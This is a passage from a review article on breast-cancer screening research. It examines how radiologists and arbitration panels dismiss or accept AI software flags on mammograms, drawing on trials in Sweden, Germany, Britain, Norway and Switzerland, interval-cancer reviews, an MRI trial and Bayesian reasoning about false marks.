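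Settling this requires knowing how many cancers were among the 1,800 AI-only flags that the panel dismissed, and how suspicious those examinations looked. To recall AI-only flags as often as single-radiologist flags, the panel would have had to recall another 181 women. If six of them had cancer, the extra recalls would have been as productive as the ones it made for single-radiologist flags. Six cancers among 1,800 flags is a low threshold, but it would be hard to choose the 181 women so that they included those six.

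The panel also had a reason to treat the two kinds of flag differently. Two radiologists had already passed every examination that only the AI flagged, while only one had passed an examination that the other radiologist flagged. Dembrower and colleagues acknowledge that the lower recall rate may reflect signs that were less obvious to a radiologist in the AI-flagged mammograms, rather than mistrust.

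Some of the cancers the two radiologists passed over were serious, though. One of the women recalled on the software's flag alone, a 55-year-old, had a 9-millimetre invasive cancer that had already spread to a lymph node. The software had scored her examination 73.

Dembrower and colleagues plan to count the interval cancers once enough time has passed. Lars Grimm of Duke University, who wrote the accompanying editorial, expected the longer follow-up to show how often the panel wrongly cleared a woman. Until then, the trial provides only indirect evidence on the cancers the panel missed.

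### A more willing panel at six German sites

In the study by Lehnen and colleagues, by comparison, the panel recalled far more women whom only the software had flagged. The researchers enrolled 15,372 women between August 2023 and February 2024 and analysed the results of 15,356. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's results. Any examination to which Transpara gave its highest risk score, 10 out of 10, went to the consensus conference even if both radiologists had passed it, and the panel could then see the software's output.

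The two radiologists alone would have sent 1,403 examinations to the conference, leading to 689 recalls and 105 detected cancers. Adding the software raised these figures to 2,264 examinations, 838 recalls and 115 cancers. Only the software flagged the additional 861 examinations. The panel dismissed 712 of them and recalled 149, which led to the detection of 10 cancers.

Results for the examinations that only radiologists flagged can also be calculated from the paper's totals. The Swedish figures appear alongside, with the two radiologist-only groups combined.

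| | Flags | Recalled | PPV of recall | Cancers found per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dembrower and colleagues: AI only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| Dembrower and colleagues: radiologists only | 2,487 | 25% | 2.9% | 0.7 |
| Lehnen and colleagues: AI only | 861 | 17% | 6.7% | 1.2 |
| Lehnen and colleagues: radiologists only | 1,041 | 40% | 3.1% | 1.2 |

Both panels were more likely to recall cases flagged by radiologists than cases flagged by the software, but both found cancer in a larger share of the software-flagged cases they recalled. The gap was much narrower in Germany.

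The German panel recalled people flagged only by AI almost four times as often as the Swedish panel did, but found about the same number of cancers per 100 flags.

If the Swedish panel had been dismissing many recognisable cancers, a more willing panel should have found noticeably more. The comparison is weak evidence against the idea that the Swedish panel was far too strict, because it rests on 10 cancers in one study and 19 in the other, too few to rule out a twofold difference. The studies also used different software, and Transpara flagged 8.0 percent of all examinations, compared with 5.5 percent for Insight MMG in Sweden.

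Nine of the ten extra cancers were invasive. All nine were sensitive to hormones, negative for the growth-promoting protein HER2, and had few dividing cells, which is the profile of slow-growing tumours. Four were purely lobular, a type that often spreads through the breast without forming a distinct lump. Across the whole study, the software flagged 13 of 14 purely lobular cancers, while the average radiologist found 7.

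The software also flagged 33 of the 36 invasive cancers that appeared as distortions of the breast tissue, compared with 24 for the average radiologist. In CADET II, older software marked distortions least often, and readers dismissed them most often. Here, the panel accepted at least some of the newer software's flags.

Lehnen and colleagues say that finding more slow-growing tumours may partly reflect overdiagnosis. If so, dismissing a flag on such a cancer would sometimes do no harm. The software also failed to flag 13 cancers. Four were triple-negative, an aggressive type, and radiologists found all of them.

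Some dismissals were evidently safe. The software gave some examinations its top score only because of calcifications, although the region itself scored below 75. None of these examinations led to a cancer diagnosis. The rest of the 712 dismissed flags are harder to judge, because the follow-up was too short to pick up interval or next-round cancers.

A rough estimate is also possible for the German study. Lehnen and colleagues cite a detection rate of about 70 percent for German screening, so the 105 cancers found by double reading imply around 45 more that would have surfaced before the next screening. On Norwegian mammograms, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that version 1.7 of the software gave its top score to 45 percent of interval cancers. At that rate, it would have flagged about 20 of the 45 in the German study. Some would be among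 the ten that the panel found, and radiologists may have flagged others, which leaves perhaps 10 to 20 among the dismissed flags. However, a top score does not mean that the software marked the right place, and in the British study it often had not.

### Britain: 93 cancers that panels overruled

Warren and colleagues chose 25,000 mammograms from each of two London screening centres, most of them taken in 2016. British women are screened every three years, so the 39 months of follow-up covered both interval and next-round cancers. After exclusions, mainly for implants or a non-standard number of images, 45,602 women remained. Of these, 723 had cancer: 352 found at the screening itself, 136 interval cancers and 235 next-round cancers.

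Each examination went through two versions of double reading. The human arm used the verdicts of its two original readers. The AI arm kept the first reader's verdict and replaced the second reader's with one from Google's mammography software. The researchers kept each centre's arbitration rule. One centre sends only disagreements to arbitration, while the other sends every examination that either reader marks for recall.

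That produced 8,732 cases for arbitration across the two arms. Twenty-two working readers from the same centres decided them in pairs. They looked at the current mammogram and any earlier one, then saw the first reader's notes and the software's output, which was a set of unscored boxes drawn around suspicious areas.

Before arbitration, at least one reader had flagged 473 of the 723 cancers in the AI arm and 403 in the human arm. Afterwards, 356 and 347 were left. Arbitration had reduced a lead of 70 cancers to 9. (These counts follow from the percentages in the paper.)

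The pairs overruled the software on 93 women with cancer. Thirteen had cancers that the original screening found, 28 had interval cancers and 52 had next-round cancers. The table compares these numbers with those for all the women the software flagged, including those the first reader also flagged. The first two totals come from rounded percentages, so they may be off by one or two.

| Outcome for the woman | Flagged by the software | Overruled | Share overruled |
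|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at that screening | about 332 | 13 | 4% |
| Interval or next-round cancer | about 105 | 80 | 76% |
| No cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 | 74% |

In arbitration, the pairs dismissed flags on future cancers just as often as flags on healthy women. If they had picked women to clear at random, they would have kept about the same share of the future cancers.

The same pattern appears in the human arm, so distrust of the software probably does not explain it. When a human reader had raised the flag, the pairs overruled about 59 percent of the future cancers and about 60 percent of the healthy women. They could not tell these cancers from normal breasts, whether the software or a human had flagged them. The pairs overruled a larger share of flags in the AI arm, which could reflect distrust or the much larger number of doubtful cases.

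The 4 percent in the top row is low partly by definition, because a cancer counts as found at screening when a real panel recalled the woman at the time, so somebody had already recognised it. Even with the same two human opinions in front of them, the pairs in the human arm failed to recall 26 of those 352 women, compared with 27 in the AI arm. A different panel evidently misses about 7 percent of recognisable cancers, with or without AI.

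### Half of the overruled flags pointed to the wrong place

Not all of the 93 are dismissals of a correct mark. Warren and colleagues knew the location of the cancer in 84 of the women and compared it with the software's boxes:

- In 24 women, the software had marked the cancer and nothing else.
- In 20, it had marked the cancer but had also drawn boxes elsewhere.
- Four women had more than one cancer, and it had marked one and missed another.
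- In 36, it had marked only places where there was no cancer.

Of the 84 women, 48 had at least one correct mark. In the other 36, the pairs of radiologists looked at the places the software had marked and correctly saw nothing worrying there. It would be a mistake to count these women's cancers as found by AI and dismissed by radiologists, but a study that records only whole-examination flags would have to count them that way.

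The figures give an approximate dismissal rate for correct marks alone. The software marked the right place for 16 percent of interval cancers and 15 percent of next-round cancers, or about 57 women. Up to 13 of the 48 dismissed correct marks could have been on cancers found at screening, so the pairs dismissed between 35 and 48 of the 57, or roughly 60 to 85 percent. That range includes the 66 and 71 percent calculated for older CAD, but the comparison is loose because the older figures cover cancers that the same reader had just missed, while the first human reader had also noticed some of the 57.

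False boxes may have made the correct ones less convincing. Women with cancer whose AI flags were overruled averaged 1.27 false boxes each, compared with 0.52 among all women with cancer and 0.12 among healthy women.

Earlier mammograms probably also mattered. About 75 percent of the 93 women had one, compared with roughly half of all cases arbitrated in the AI arm. Readers said the earlier images had changed their decision in about two-thirds of these cases (the paper gives 65.7 percent in one place and 71 percent in another). The readers knew that the software did not look at earlier images. A spot that has looked the same for three years is usually harmless, so clearing it is sensible practice, but it was the wrong decision for these women.

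The readers were dissatisfied with the software's assessment in 87 percent of the 93 cases, against 48 percent of all AI-arm cases. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a reader who overrules a flag is likely to call it unsatisfactory. The survey at the end is slightly better evidence. Of the 21 readers who answered, 15 said they "somewhat trusted" the software, the second-lowest of five options, and 12 complained that it flagged too many calcifications. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before the study.

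### What it would have cost to accept every flag

For each cancer they wrongly overruled, the pairs correctly cleared about 25 healthy women. If they had accepted all 2,400 flags they dismissed, the recall rate in the AI arm would have risen from 3.9 to about 9.2 percent. Just under 4 in 100 of the additional women recalled would have had cancer, and only 2 in 100 would have had a cancer that the AI was known to have marked correctly.

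Whether the dismissed flags justified recall depends on the programme. The Swedish panel accepted a positive predictive value (PPV) of 3.4 percent when a single radiologist raised the flag. In the British AI arm, 20 percent of recalled women had cancer within the follow-up period, so the dismissed flags were poor grounds for recall by that programme's standards. The useful question is whether a panel could have picked out a subset of them with a higher PPV.

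The 93 is also an upper limit on the cancers that arbitration missed. Warren and colleagues count a recall as a success if the woman had cancer within 39 months, but tests after a recall in 2016 might not have found a cancer that screening detected in 2019. To judge the software's boxes, experts marked the place on the old mammogram where the cancer later appeared, and in some women there may have been little to see there at the time.

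The software's results look different when arbitration is left out. In a companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran the same Google system on mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services. It flagged 25.0 percent of the interval cancers and 25.1 percent of the next-round cancers. Of the cancers it flagged, it located more than 85 percent in the correct breast, but it marked the exact lesion in only 58 percent of the interval cancers and 53 percent of the next-round cancers.

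Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader with AI and calculated that detection would rise by 17.7 percent. Their simulation compares what the readers flagged before arbitration. Warren and colleagues' figures show almost the same advantage at that stage, 17 percent (473 cancers to 403). After people arbitrated the cases, the advantage was under 3 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

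Fiona Gilbert led the work on readers' responses in CADET II and is an author of both British papers. She said in Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* that the arbitration results would help determine how the coming EDITH trial handles examinations that the software flags but a human reader considers normal. EDITH will compare several AI products at 30 British sites.

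## Whether the flagged cancers could have been recognised

So far, every dismissed correct mark has counted against the radiologist. That is fair only if the radiologist could have seen something at the marked spot that justified a recall. When a woman develops cancer a year after screening, her earlier mammogram may show an obvious mass, a faint irregularity or nothing at all, and the software may have marked the right place in any of these cases.

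### How reviewers classify interval cancers

When radiologists compare a screening mammogram with the images from the later diagnosis, European guidelines give them four categories, which Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, define as follows:

- **False negative:** an obvious finding at the cancer site, and so a potential reader error.
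- **Minimal sign, significant:** a subtle finding that would not necessarily warrant recall.
- **Minimal sign, non-specific:** something visible at the site, but nothing that called for recall.
- **True negative:** no finding at the site that warranted recall.

Only a false negative is plainly a mistake. The middle categories are judgement calls, and reviewers who know the outcome judge them differently because of hindsight bias. A reviewer who knows that a cancer grew in the upper part of the left breast will search there and often find something to point to. Moshina and colleagues cite a systematic review in which the share of interval cancers attributed to reader error ranged from 4 to 40 percent, depending on the review method. Reviewers find more false negatives when they know the outcome and see only cancers than when they read blind or with healthy women's mammograms mixed in, as Lång,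 Hofvind and colleagues (2021) explain in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*

Burhenne's blinded panels would have recalled only 115 of the 286 women whose cancer was visible in retrospect. Part of that gap arises because the panels were judging whether to recall each woman, and a visible spot does not always warrant recall.

The reviewers in three more recent studies had different amounts of information. The Norwegian radiologists in Moshina's team knew the biopsy-confirmed location of each cancer from the start. Lång's two Swedish reviewers knew that every woman had developed cancer, but looked at the screening mammogram before the diagnostic one. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), the Swiss mammograms were mixed with normal ones,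 and three radiologists first read them independently without knowing where any cancer was. They then decided together which women they would have sent for further tests.

| | Interval cancers | False negative | Minimal signs | True negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshina and colleagues: location known | 46 | 8 (17%) | 19 (41%) | 19 (41%) |
| Lång and colleagues: outcome known, location shown later | 429 | 56 (13%) | 113 (26%) | 260 (61%) |
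| Subelack and colleagues: blinded | 119 | 37 (31%) "potentially missed" | Not used | 82 (69%) "without retrospective abnormalities" |

In the first review, 59 percent of the cancers showed any sign, compared with 39 percent in the second, and the blinded panel would have acted on 31 percent. Hindsight bias would produce this order, but the groups also differed in other ways. The Norwegian women had tomosynthesis, which reconstructs the breast in thin slices, and four in five of the Swedish women had dense breasts, which hide tumours.

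Even the blinded 31 percent may be too high. The Swiss reviewers received 242 interval cancers (the software could process only 119 of them) and 90 normal mammograms, so nearly three-quarters of the women had cancer. Reviewers who sensed this would have recalled women more readily than in ordinary screening. Subelack and colleagues do not report how many of the 90 normal mammograms the reviewers would also have recalled.

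A consensus conference had discussed 23 of the 37 potentially missed cancers at the time, so the original readers had not simply overlooked them. Fifteen of the women had further tests, including some biopsies, that did not find the cancer. For those 15, accepting a correct mark would have led to the same unsuccessful recall, unless the mark directed the tests to a different spot.

The software in the Swiss study, ProFound AI, did best on the cancers that people could also see. It gave a score of 50 or more out of 100 to 19 of the 37 potentially missed cancers and to 11 of the other 82, or 13.4 percent. The paper gives the same percentage for women without breast cancer. If that figure is right, the software was no more likely to give a high score to a cancer the panel could not see than to a healthy breast.

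The Swiss programme now uses the software as a third reader and sends every examination with a score of 55 or more to the conference. Based on the counts in the paper's table, this rule would have flagged 27 of the 119 cancers, 15 of which the conference had already discussed. The reviewing panel would have recalled 5 of the other 12 and cleared 7.

### A radiologist can check a location, but not a score

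Subelack and colleagues did not know where each cancer was, so they could not tell whether the software had marked it. This is a serious gap because a radiologist can inspect a marked area but can only believe or disbelieve a score given without a location.

Lång and colleagues counted an interval cancer as potentially detectable only if it was visible in retrospect and Transpara had marked it correctly. The software gave its top score to 143 of the 429 interval cancers (33 percent). Reviewers could see 96 of these in retrospect, and the software had marked 83 of the 96 in the right place, which is 19 percent of all 429. But about a tenth of all women get the top score, far more than any programme would recall. If the threshold is set to flag 4 percent of women, the share of interval cancers that were potentially detectable falls to 11 percent, and if it is set to flag 1 percent, the share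 falls to 5 percent.

Marks become less accurate as cancers become harder to see. In *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* (Koch, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), four radiologists checked Transpara's marks on examinations with the top score. The marks were right for all 126 cancers that screening had found, but for only 93 of 120 interval cancers (78 percent). The software marked the right place in both views of the breast for 79 percent of the screen-detected cancers, but for only 22 percent of the interval cancers. Most correct marks on interval cancers therefore appeared in only one view, which makes them less convincing. Koch and colleagues doubt that subtle findings in a single view would lead to recall in practice.

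On the Norwegian tomosynthesis images, a later version of Transpara gave an intermediate or high score to 27 of the 46 interval cancers. Its highest-scoring mark was on the cancer in 16 of those 27 (35 percent of all 46) and elsewhere in the other 11 (24 percent).

Moshina and colleagues point out that a woman recalled because of a wrong mark might still have her real cancer found during the tests. That would be an argument, though, for acting on the score regardless of what the radiologist sees at the marked spot.

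### What reviewers saw at the correct marks

If dismissed correct marks were mostly errors, reviewers who looked at the same spots later should have found obvious cancers. Mostly they did not.

Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) looked furthest back, in *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*. They studied 281 Norwegian women whose cancer had been found at screening and who had also attended the two previous rounds, two and four years earlier. In 61 of these women, at least one of two AI programs (Insight MMG and one developed in Norway) ranked both earlier mammograms in the top 10 percent for risk. Two radiologists who knew the outcome then examined the earlier images.

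Four years before diagnosis, Insight MMG had marked the site of the future cancer in 26 of its 43 cases, and the Norwegian program had done so in 27 of 47. Two years before, each had marked 35. The table shows how reviewers classified the correctly marked cancers in this study and the two interval-cancer reviews. (The 5 non-specific signs in the second row follow by subtraction.)

| | Correctly marked | False negative | Minimal sign, significant | Minimal sign, non-specific | True negative |
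|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues: interval cancers with top score | 93 | 13 | 12 | 31 | 37 |
| Moshina and colleagues: interval cancers on tomosynthesis | 16 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Martiniussen and colleagues: 2 years before, Insight MMG | 35 | 1 | 3 | 22 | 9 |
| 2 years before, Norwegian program | 35 | 2 | 4 | 17 | 12 |
| 4 years before, Insight MMG | 26 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 13 |
| 4 years before, Norwegian program | 27 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 15 |

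In Koch's review, 13 of the 93 correct marks (14 percent) were on cancers that a reader should clearly have recalled. Including cancers with significant minimal signs raises the count to 25 (27 percent). The reviewers saw both the software's marks and the diagnostic images, so they were well placed to see what had triggered each mark.

Moshina's figures are higher than Koch's. Of the 16 correct marks, 5 were on obvious cancers, or 10 if cancers with significant minimal signs are included. Those 10 make up 22 percent of all the interval cancers in the study, which is the most that AI could have helped radiologists recognise on these images. The marks could not have influenced the reviewers, who did not see them. But 16 cancers is a very small sample, and the difference from Koch's review could come from chance, tomosynthesis or the newer version of the software.

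Reviewers classed 83 to 89 percent of the marks placed years before diagnosis as true negative or non-specific, but they saw signs at more of the correctly marked sites as diagnosis approached. Four years before diagnosis, they classed about half of these sites as true negative. At two years, they recorded at least a minimal sign at 26 of the 35 sites marked by Insight MMG and 23 of the 35 marked by the Norwegian program, although they thought few of these signs justified recall. Wherever a program had failed to mark the cancer site, the reviewers had seen nothing there either. The programs seem to respond largely to signs that people can also see, at least faintly.

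These women are a selected group. All of them developed cancer, and all had high scores twice in a row, while most of the 281 did not. A radiologist in ordinary screening sees the same faint signs in many women who will stay healthy.

### The same kinds of mark in healthy women

Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, examined 120 mammograms that both programs had ranked in the top 5 percent, from women who remained free of cancer through two further screening rounds. About 70 percent of the software's marks were on calcifications alone, most of them "amorphous", meaning too small or hazy to have a clear shape. The researchers also reviewed 120 screen-detected cancers with equally high scores. The most common sign in these was a spiculated mass, which has spikes radiating from it. It appeared in 29 percent of the cancer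 cases and in none of the healthy women.

Calcifications, the only sign in a quarter of those cancers, are harder to judge. In the study of earlier mammograms, they were the most common visible sign two years before diagnosis, present in 17 of the 61 women. Their shape can help distinguish cancer. Among cancers with calcifications, 38 percent had the "fine pleomorphic" kind, which vary in size and shape, compared with 1 percent among healthy women. But a quarter had the amorphous kind, which is the most common kind in healthy women. A radiologist who dismisses marks on amorphous calcifications will usually be right, but will sometimes dismiss a cancer that looks like harmless calcifications.

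The reviewers found healthy women's examinations much less suspicious when they could compare them with earlier mammograms, which were available for half of the 120 women. They scored 4 of 60 examinations "probably benign" or higher, the level that sends a Norwegian woman to arbitration, when they had earlier images, and 25 of 60 when they did not. They gave these scores even though they knew that none of the women had cancer, and both original radiologists had scored all these examinations as normal. Martiniussen and colleagues connect the higher scores to automation bias, because the reviewers were looking at AI-marked regions. Hindsight should have made the reviewers more likely to call the examinations normal, so a mark can evidently make harmless tissue look suspicious even to someone who knows it is harmless.

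### Invisible signals or too strict a standard

Radiologists may dismiss correct marks because the software uses patterns in the image that people cannot see. A radiologist shown a box around normal-looking tissue has nothing to confirm. Koch's review supports this explanation for some cancers. In 24 of the 93 correctly marked cases, four radiologists who knew exactly where the cancer would appear could find no feature there. The marks placed four years early also support it. Martiniussen and colleagues counted a mark as correct only if it fell within the boundary of the later cancer, so luck is unlikely to explain all of these marks.

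The tomosynthesis review offers less support. Seven of the true-negative cancers had a mark, but only one mark was in the right place. Moshina and colleagues think most of their true negatives were fast-growing tumours that did not yet show at screening, since 17 of the 19 were detected more than a year later. If so, neither software nor radiologists could have found them on those images.

The other explanation is that the signs are visible but radiologists require stronger signs than they should. Something was visible at the marked spot in the remaining 69 of Koch's 93 cases, yet the reviewers still classified the mammogram as true negative in 13 of them. Likewise, the correct marks that readers ignored in CADET II were mostly on subtle lesions.

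The four categories cannot show whether the standard is too strict, because they are based on it. "Non-specific" means that reviewers do not think recall is probable, which describes what radiologists normally do with such a sign rather than the chance that it is cancer. In both Norwegian studies from 2026 that looked back from known cancers, the reviewers also worked in the screening service whose mammograms they reviewed, so they probably shared its habits. If a whole profession set its recall threshold too high, its reviewers would classify the resulting misses as unavoidable.

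The most relevant figure is how often a faint sign with a top AI score turns out to be cancer, compared with the other findings for which programmes recall women. None of these reviews can provide this figure, because they look back at women whose outcome is already known.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could show radiologists correctly marked cancers mixed with equally high-scoring spots from healthy women, without saying which is which. If the radiologists rated the cancers as more suspicious, the signs would be visible and a lower threshold would catch some of the cancers. If they could not tell the two groups apart, asking them to look harder would be useless. The British arbitration study came close to this test, and its readers could not tell future cancers from healthy breasts. However, many of the flags pointed to the wrong place, which would make the readers look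 worse than they were.

A programme could also recall women on the score alone and see who has cancer. Ordinary follow-up tests may not settle the question, since they missed the cancers of the 15 Swiss women. A negative MRI scan would be better evidence that no cancer was present.

### MRI after a normal mammogram and a high score

The Swedish trial ScreenTrustMRI used software called AISmartDensity to score the mammograms of women whom radiologists at Karolinska University Hospital had just cleared. The trial offered places to women with the highest scores, roughly the top 7 percent, and randomly assigned 1,315 volunteers to have an MRI scan or not. Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* that 559 women had the scan and 36 of them had cancer, or 64 per 1,000. Most of the cancers were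 invasive, with a median size of 13 millimetres.

The main results followed in November 2026. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports how many women had, within 27 months, an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 millimetres or cancer in the lymph nodes. The rate was 26.1 per 1,000 in the group without MRI (about 17 women) and 4.8 per 1,000 in the group offered it (about 3 women). *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026) gives a rate of just under 3 per 1,000 among women with low scores, who were not part of the randomised comparison.

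High scores therefore helped identify cancer in women whose mammograms radiologists had cleared. About 6 percent of the women scanned with MRI had cancer, compared with 3.4 percent of the women whom the ScreenTrustCAD panel recalled after a single radiologist flagged them. The volunteers may have had a higher risk than women who declined. A first MRI scan also finds cancers that have built up over several years, so later rounds would find fewer.

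The trial does not show that radiologists should have recognised these 36 cancers on the mammograms. AISmartDensity averages three scores: one for signs of cancer, one for how easily the breast tissue could hide a tumour, and one for the woman's underlying risk. In 16 of the 36 women, the tissue or risk score was higher than the score for signs of cancer. A woman can get a high average because her breasts are hard to read, even if the mammogram shows no suspicious spot. In the other 20, the score for signs of cancer was at least as high as the other two, so the software may have been responding to something at a particular place.

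Salim and colleagues write that, in hindsight, some of the mammograms could be seen as showing subtle suspicious findings. They plan to have radiologists reassess every mammogram in the trial to find out whether those signs would have been enough for a correct recall.

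## Why marks that are rarely right are discounted

A radiologist who could recognise a marked cancer still has to find it among many false marks. Nishikawa worked out the proportions for Yeager. Among 1,000 screened women, about four have cancer, and a radiologist may miss one of the four. Older software puts 0.5 false marks on each image, or two on a four-image mammogram. Over 1,000 mammograms, the radiologist sees about 2,000 false marks and one that could reveal a missed cancer.

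The software helps with a missed cancer only if it marks the cancer and the radiologist believes the mark. Health Imaging quotes Nishikawa and colleagues as saying that if radiologists recognise a third of correct marks, "it may take several thousand screening mammograms" before they find the software useful. With one missed cancer per 1,000 women, a third comes to one success per 3,000 mammograms, provided the software marks every missed cancer. In Nishikawa and colleagues' experiment, it marked only about 13 of the 31 cancers that each radiologist had missed, and the radiologist acted on 3.75 of those 13. At that rate, the software would help about once in 8,000 mammograms. A radiologist who reads 2,000 a year would wait four years for a success and see about 16,000 false marks in the meantime.

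### How much a flag should change the estimate

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a woman has cancer once the software has flagged her mammogram. Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, use it in this form:

P(cancer | flag) = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

Here *b* is the base rate, the share of all screened women who have cancer. The hit rate, *h*, is the share of women with cancer whom the software flags (its sensitivity), and the false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of healthy women it flags (one minus its specificity). The top of the fraction is the share of screened women who have cancer and are flagged, and the bottom is the share who are flagged, with or without cancer.

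The table applies the rule to 100,000 women, with a base rate of 0.5 percent and a hit rate of 95 percent.

| | False-alarm rate 5% | False-alarm rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 500 | 500 |
| Flagged women with cancer | 475 | 475 |
| Flagged women without cancer | 4,975 | 49,750 |
| Chance that a flagged woman has cancer | 8.7% | 0.9% |

The software catches the same cancers in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from false alarms among healthy women, who outnumber the women with cancer by 199 to 1. With a false-alarm rate of 50 percent, a flag raises the chance of cancer from 0.5 percent to just under 1 percent.

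Real software has performed about as badly as the example in the right-hand column. *Evaluation of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) in Screening Automated Breast Ultrasound* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2022) studied 846 women, five of whom had cancer. The software had a sensitivity of 60 percent and a specificity of 59 percent, and 0.9 percent of its positive results were right.

Older mammography software left a mark somewhere on most normal mammograms. *Reduction of False-Positive Markings on Mammograms* compared an older program with AI CAD on the same 242 cancer-free examinations. The older program put false marks on 83 percent of them and the AI on 52 percent. With a false-mark rate of 83 percent, a mark would raise a woman's estimated chance of cancer only from 0.5 to 0.57 percent, even if the program marked 95 percent of cancers. The presence of a mark is therefore almost no evidence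 of cancer, and the radiologist has to judge by what is visible at the marked spot.

Bayes' rule also shows how strong the evidence at a marked spot would have to be for a recall. In Nishikawa's example, the odds start at one helpful mark to 2,000 false ones. In ScreenTrustCAD, about 3.4 percent of the women the Swedish panel recalled on a single radiologist's word turned out to have cancer, which is odds of 1 to 28. To reach those odds, the radiologist would need to see something at the marked spot that is about 70 times as common at missed cancers as at false marks.

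The eight radiologists in Nishikawa's experiment did not separate the marks that well. They acted on 29 percent of correct marks on cancers they had missed and on fewer than 2 percent of false marks, a ratio of about 17. If they had applied the same standard in ordinary screening, they would have recalled about 33 more women in every 1,000 and found cancer in roughly one of every 115 of those extra women. Few programmes would accept that, so a sensible radiologist would be stricter in the clinic and would dismiss more correct marks along with the false ones.

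### The Texas radiologists who rejected 97.4 percent of marks

Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey published one of the first large studies of the software in everyday practice. According to Oncology NEWS International's *Use of CAD Increases the Early Detection of Breast Cancer by 20%*, one of two experienced radiologists at a centre in Plano, Texas, read each of 12,860 women's mammograms unaided, then immediately rechecked the areas the software had marked. Nover and colleagues report that the radiologists rejected 97.4 percent of the marks.

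That figure is a poor measure of how well they used the software. By Nishikawa's arithmetic, the software would put about 26,000 false marks on 12,860 mammograms and at most 13 marks on missed cancers. If the radiologists acted on all 13 rather than none, the overall rejection rate would fall by only 0.05 percentage points.

The screening found 49 cancers. The radiologist and the software both picked out 32 of them, the radiologist alone picked out 9, and the radiologist reported the other 8 only after seeing the software's marks. The recall rate rose from 6.5 to 7.7 percent, which meant recalling about 154 more women, and about one in 19 of them had cancer. The radiologists dismissed nearly all the marks but still acted on some that pointed to cancers they would otherwise have missed, one per 1,600 mammograms.

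However, the eight extra cancers may overstate how much the software helped. Nishikawa pointed out at a 2011 conference, reported by AuntMinnie, that radiologists who know they will get a second look may read the mammogram less carefully the first time. They may then credit the software with cancers they would normally have found alone. The study also could not count cancers that the software marked and the radiologist dismissed, because these would have been found later and so would not be among the 49.

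Radiologists seem to look at the marks before rejecting them. Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation time for screening mammography*, suspected that radiologists disregarded marks when there were many. They timed ten radiologists on 1,832 routine mammograms averaging 2.8 marks each. Each additional mark lengthened the reading by about 4 percent, or five seconds on a two-minute reading.

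Schwartz and colleagues measured the time between one signed report and the next, so they could not confirm that the radiologists spent the extra seconds on the marks. Mammograms with many marks may also be harder to read for other reasons, although the analysis adjusted for breast density, the number of images and the radiologist's final assessment. Still, the result makes it unlikely that radiologists simply ignore the software.

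### Given the rates, radiologists overestimate the risk

If radiologists discount marks because they understand the arithmetic, they should do well when given the numbers. Branch and colleagues tested this on 28 radiologists, three of them mammography specialists, at two annual meetings of the Radiological Society of North America.

Each radiologist judged 20 hypothetical mammograms without seeing any images. A screen showed the base rate (0.5 or 5 percent), the hit rate (95 or 100 percent), the false-alarm rate (5 to 95 percent) and the software's result (positive or negative). It gave the rates both as fractions and as counts, such as 5 in 1,000. The radiologist then moved a slider to estimate the chance that the woman had cancer.

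On average, the radiologists overestimated the chance by 30 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 31. The correct chance under Bayes' rule averages about 5 percent across all the cases, so their average estimate must have been about 35 percent. The base rate made no statistically significant difference to their estimates, but it should have made a large one. After a positive verdict, the correct chance is roughly six to ten times as high at a base rate of 5 percent as at 0.5 percent.

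The radiologists responded to the software's false-alarm rate when its result was positive but neglected it when the result was negative. They also overestimated the risk of cancer after a negative result from software with a perfect hit rate, when the chance of cancer is exactly zero.

Part of the overestimate may come from the test's design. Most of the right answers were close to zero, so nearly every large error would be too high. A radiologist who was unsure and left the slider near the middle would overshoot by about 45 points. The volunteers also had only a few minutes each, and most of the 28 did not specialise in breast imaging.

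In a second experiment, 25 people with no medical background did the same task and overestimated the chance of cancer by 37 points. They also decided whether to recall each woman, and recalled 83 percent of those with a positive verdict. They recalled women more often when they estimated a higher chance of cancer. Branch and colleagues did not ask the radiologists for recall decisions.

These results don't explain why radiologists dismiss marks, because people who underweight the base rate should trust a positive result too much and recall too many women. Yet the radiologists in Plano rejected nearly all marks, and Nishikawa's readers rejected most of the correct ones that could have helped them. The low base rate makes dismissing most marks the right policy, but it can't be the whole reason radiologists do it.

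The radiologists in Branch's test had no mammogram to look at, so they could not form their own opinion to compare with the software's result. That cannot be the only difference, because radiologists sometimes trust the software too much even when they can see the image. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, readers saw eight chest X-rays from patients without the disease that AI had wrongly labeled abnormal. Their false positive rate rose from 51 percent without AI to between 80 and 86 percent with it. Eight X-rays is a very small sample, and the confidence intervals were wide.

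Radiologists who work with AI every day report the opposite attitude. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 users of a program that looks for bleeding in the skull. Only 12 thought its false alerts were infrequent enough to be acceptable, and only 2 trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. The survey relied on self-reports, and these studies concern different diseases. But the contrast may arise because radiologists learn to distrust alerts by working through many false ones, which a short experiment gives them little chance to do.

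### Why experience does not correct the habit

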